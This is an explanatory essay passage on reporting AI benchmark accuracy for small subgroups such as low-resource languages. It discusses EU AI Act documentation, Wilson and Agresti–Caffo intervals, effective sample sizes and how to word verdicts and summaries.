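The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to look for bias in their data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) write in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that how to do so is "completely undefined". They acknowledge that vague wording allows flexibility but think it also creates legal risk.

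The Act's list of required technical documentation includes a system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for. The list doesn't set a minimum sample size or require confidence intervals, so a provider could apparently meet this requirement with a score based on 20 cases.

Arawjo notes that NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators for confidence intervals in their proposed guidelines, but don't recommend methods for small samples. An evaluator could follow the guidelines and still use the Wald interval on 20 items.

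Wu and Bodhwani come closest to combining the two requirements. In their review of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, they call for benchmark documentation to include "uncertainty or minimum-count rules" as well as a list of demographic groups. They also want researchers to report each group's effective sample size and whether people stated their own group, a computer inferred it, or the researchers made it up. The call for rules is sensible, but a rule for reporting uncertainty seems much better than a minimum count, which on its own would hide small groups.

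### A model report

The table below shows what a report could look like. The first two rows are the running example, and the other three are made up to show how the verdicts work.

| Group | Items | Effective items | Score | 95% interval (Wilson) | Difference from English, with 95% interval (Agresti–Caffo) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (reference) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 93% to 96% | – | – |
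| Swahili | 20 | 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% | −10 points (−29 to +3) | undetermined |
| Language A | 300 | 300 | 85% | 81% to 89% | −10 points (−14 to −6) | gap shown |
| Language B | 300 | 300 | 95% | 92% to 97% | 0 points (−3 to +3) | gap ruled out |
| Language C | 1,000 | 79 | 90% | 81% to 95% | −5 points (−13 to +1) | undetermined |

Before the test, the evaluator chooses the smallest gap that would matter, here five points. "Gap shown" means the whole interval for the difference is below zero. "Gap ruled out" means the whole interval is above −5, so a gap of five points or more is unlikely. Any other result is "undetermined". An interval from −4 to −1 meets both definitions, and the report should then say that there is a gap but it is smaller than five points.

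The Agresti–Caffo interval adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each group, then calculates a Wald interval for the difference. For Swahili, this gives 18/22 and 951/1,002, or 81.8% and 94.9%. The difference is −13.1 points and the margin is 16.2, so the interval runs from −29 to +3. (If the Swahili items were translations of English ones, an interval for paired items would be better.)

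Newcombe's interval, a reasonable alternative that combines the two Wilson intervals, runs from −31.1 to −0.1 and would change the verdict to "gap shown". The evaluator should therefore name the method in advance, and readers shouldn't treat a result this close to the threshold as settled either way. With many groups, the intervals also need a correction for multiple comparisons.

Language C, which reuses the earlier example of 1,000 items from 25 templates, shows why the report needs a column for effective items. Treating the items as independent would give an interval from −7 to −3 and a verdict of "gap shown".

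The intervals don't reflect who or what graded the answers, whether the items are translations, or how the evaluator chose them, so a few notes below the table can cover these points. If the items come from real people, the evaluator has to check every row for small counts before publishing it.

### Will readers understand the intervals?

Parker's presentation gives the arguments for and against withholding imprecise estimates. Supporters of withholding don't fully trust readers, who may misinterpret an estimate and then blame the agency. They add that people who calculate the figures themselves from the public data may be better able to interpret them. Opponents trust readers and argue that people need information on small groups to make decisions, even though the data may never meet the usual standards.

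Some evidence suggests that presentation makes a difference. Arawjo cites research in which people drew better conclusions from gradient plots, where the colour fades as values become less plausible, than from bar charts with error bars. One plausible reason is that an error bar has a sharp edge, which may suggest that every value inside it is equally likely. But this research doesn't show how well readers understand a table like the one above, and neither does the small leaderboard trial by Jung and colleagues, whose participants had all worked on AI models.

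The model report has a separate column for the difference, so readers don't have to judge a gap by whether two intervals overlap, and its verdict states the result in words. The verdict most open to misuse is "undetermined", which a developer could present as "no gap found". Giving the interval next to it makes that harder, because readers can see that a gap of 29 points is still possible.

A stronger objection is that nobody will read the table. A benchmark with 50 languages would have 50 rows and seven columns, and readers could easily miss a serious failure. A good summary would solve this without shortening the table. The report could open with a sentence such as "Of the 49 languages compared with English, 4 show a gap, 15 don't, and 30 have too few items to tell", and then name the four. The full table could come at the end, sorted by verdict and then by the largest gap that the data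 allow.

A summary like this also puts pressure on the developer to add test items, because its first sentence reports that thirty languages are undetermined. If the report just left those results out, nobody would ask about them.
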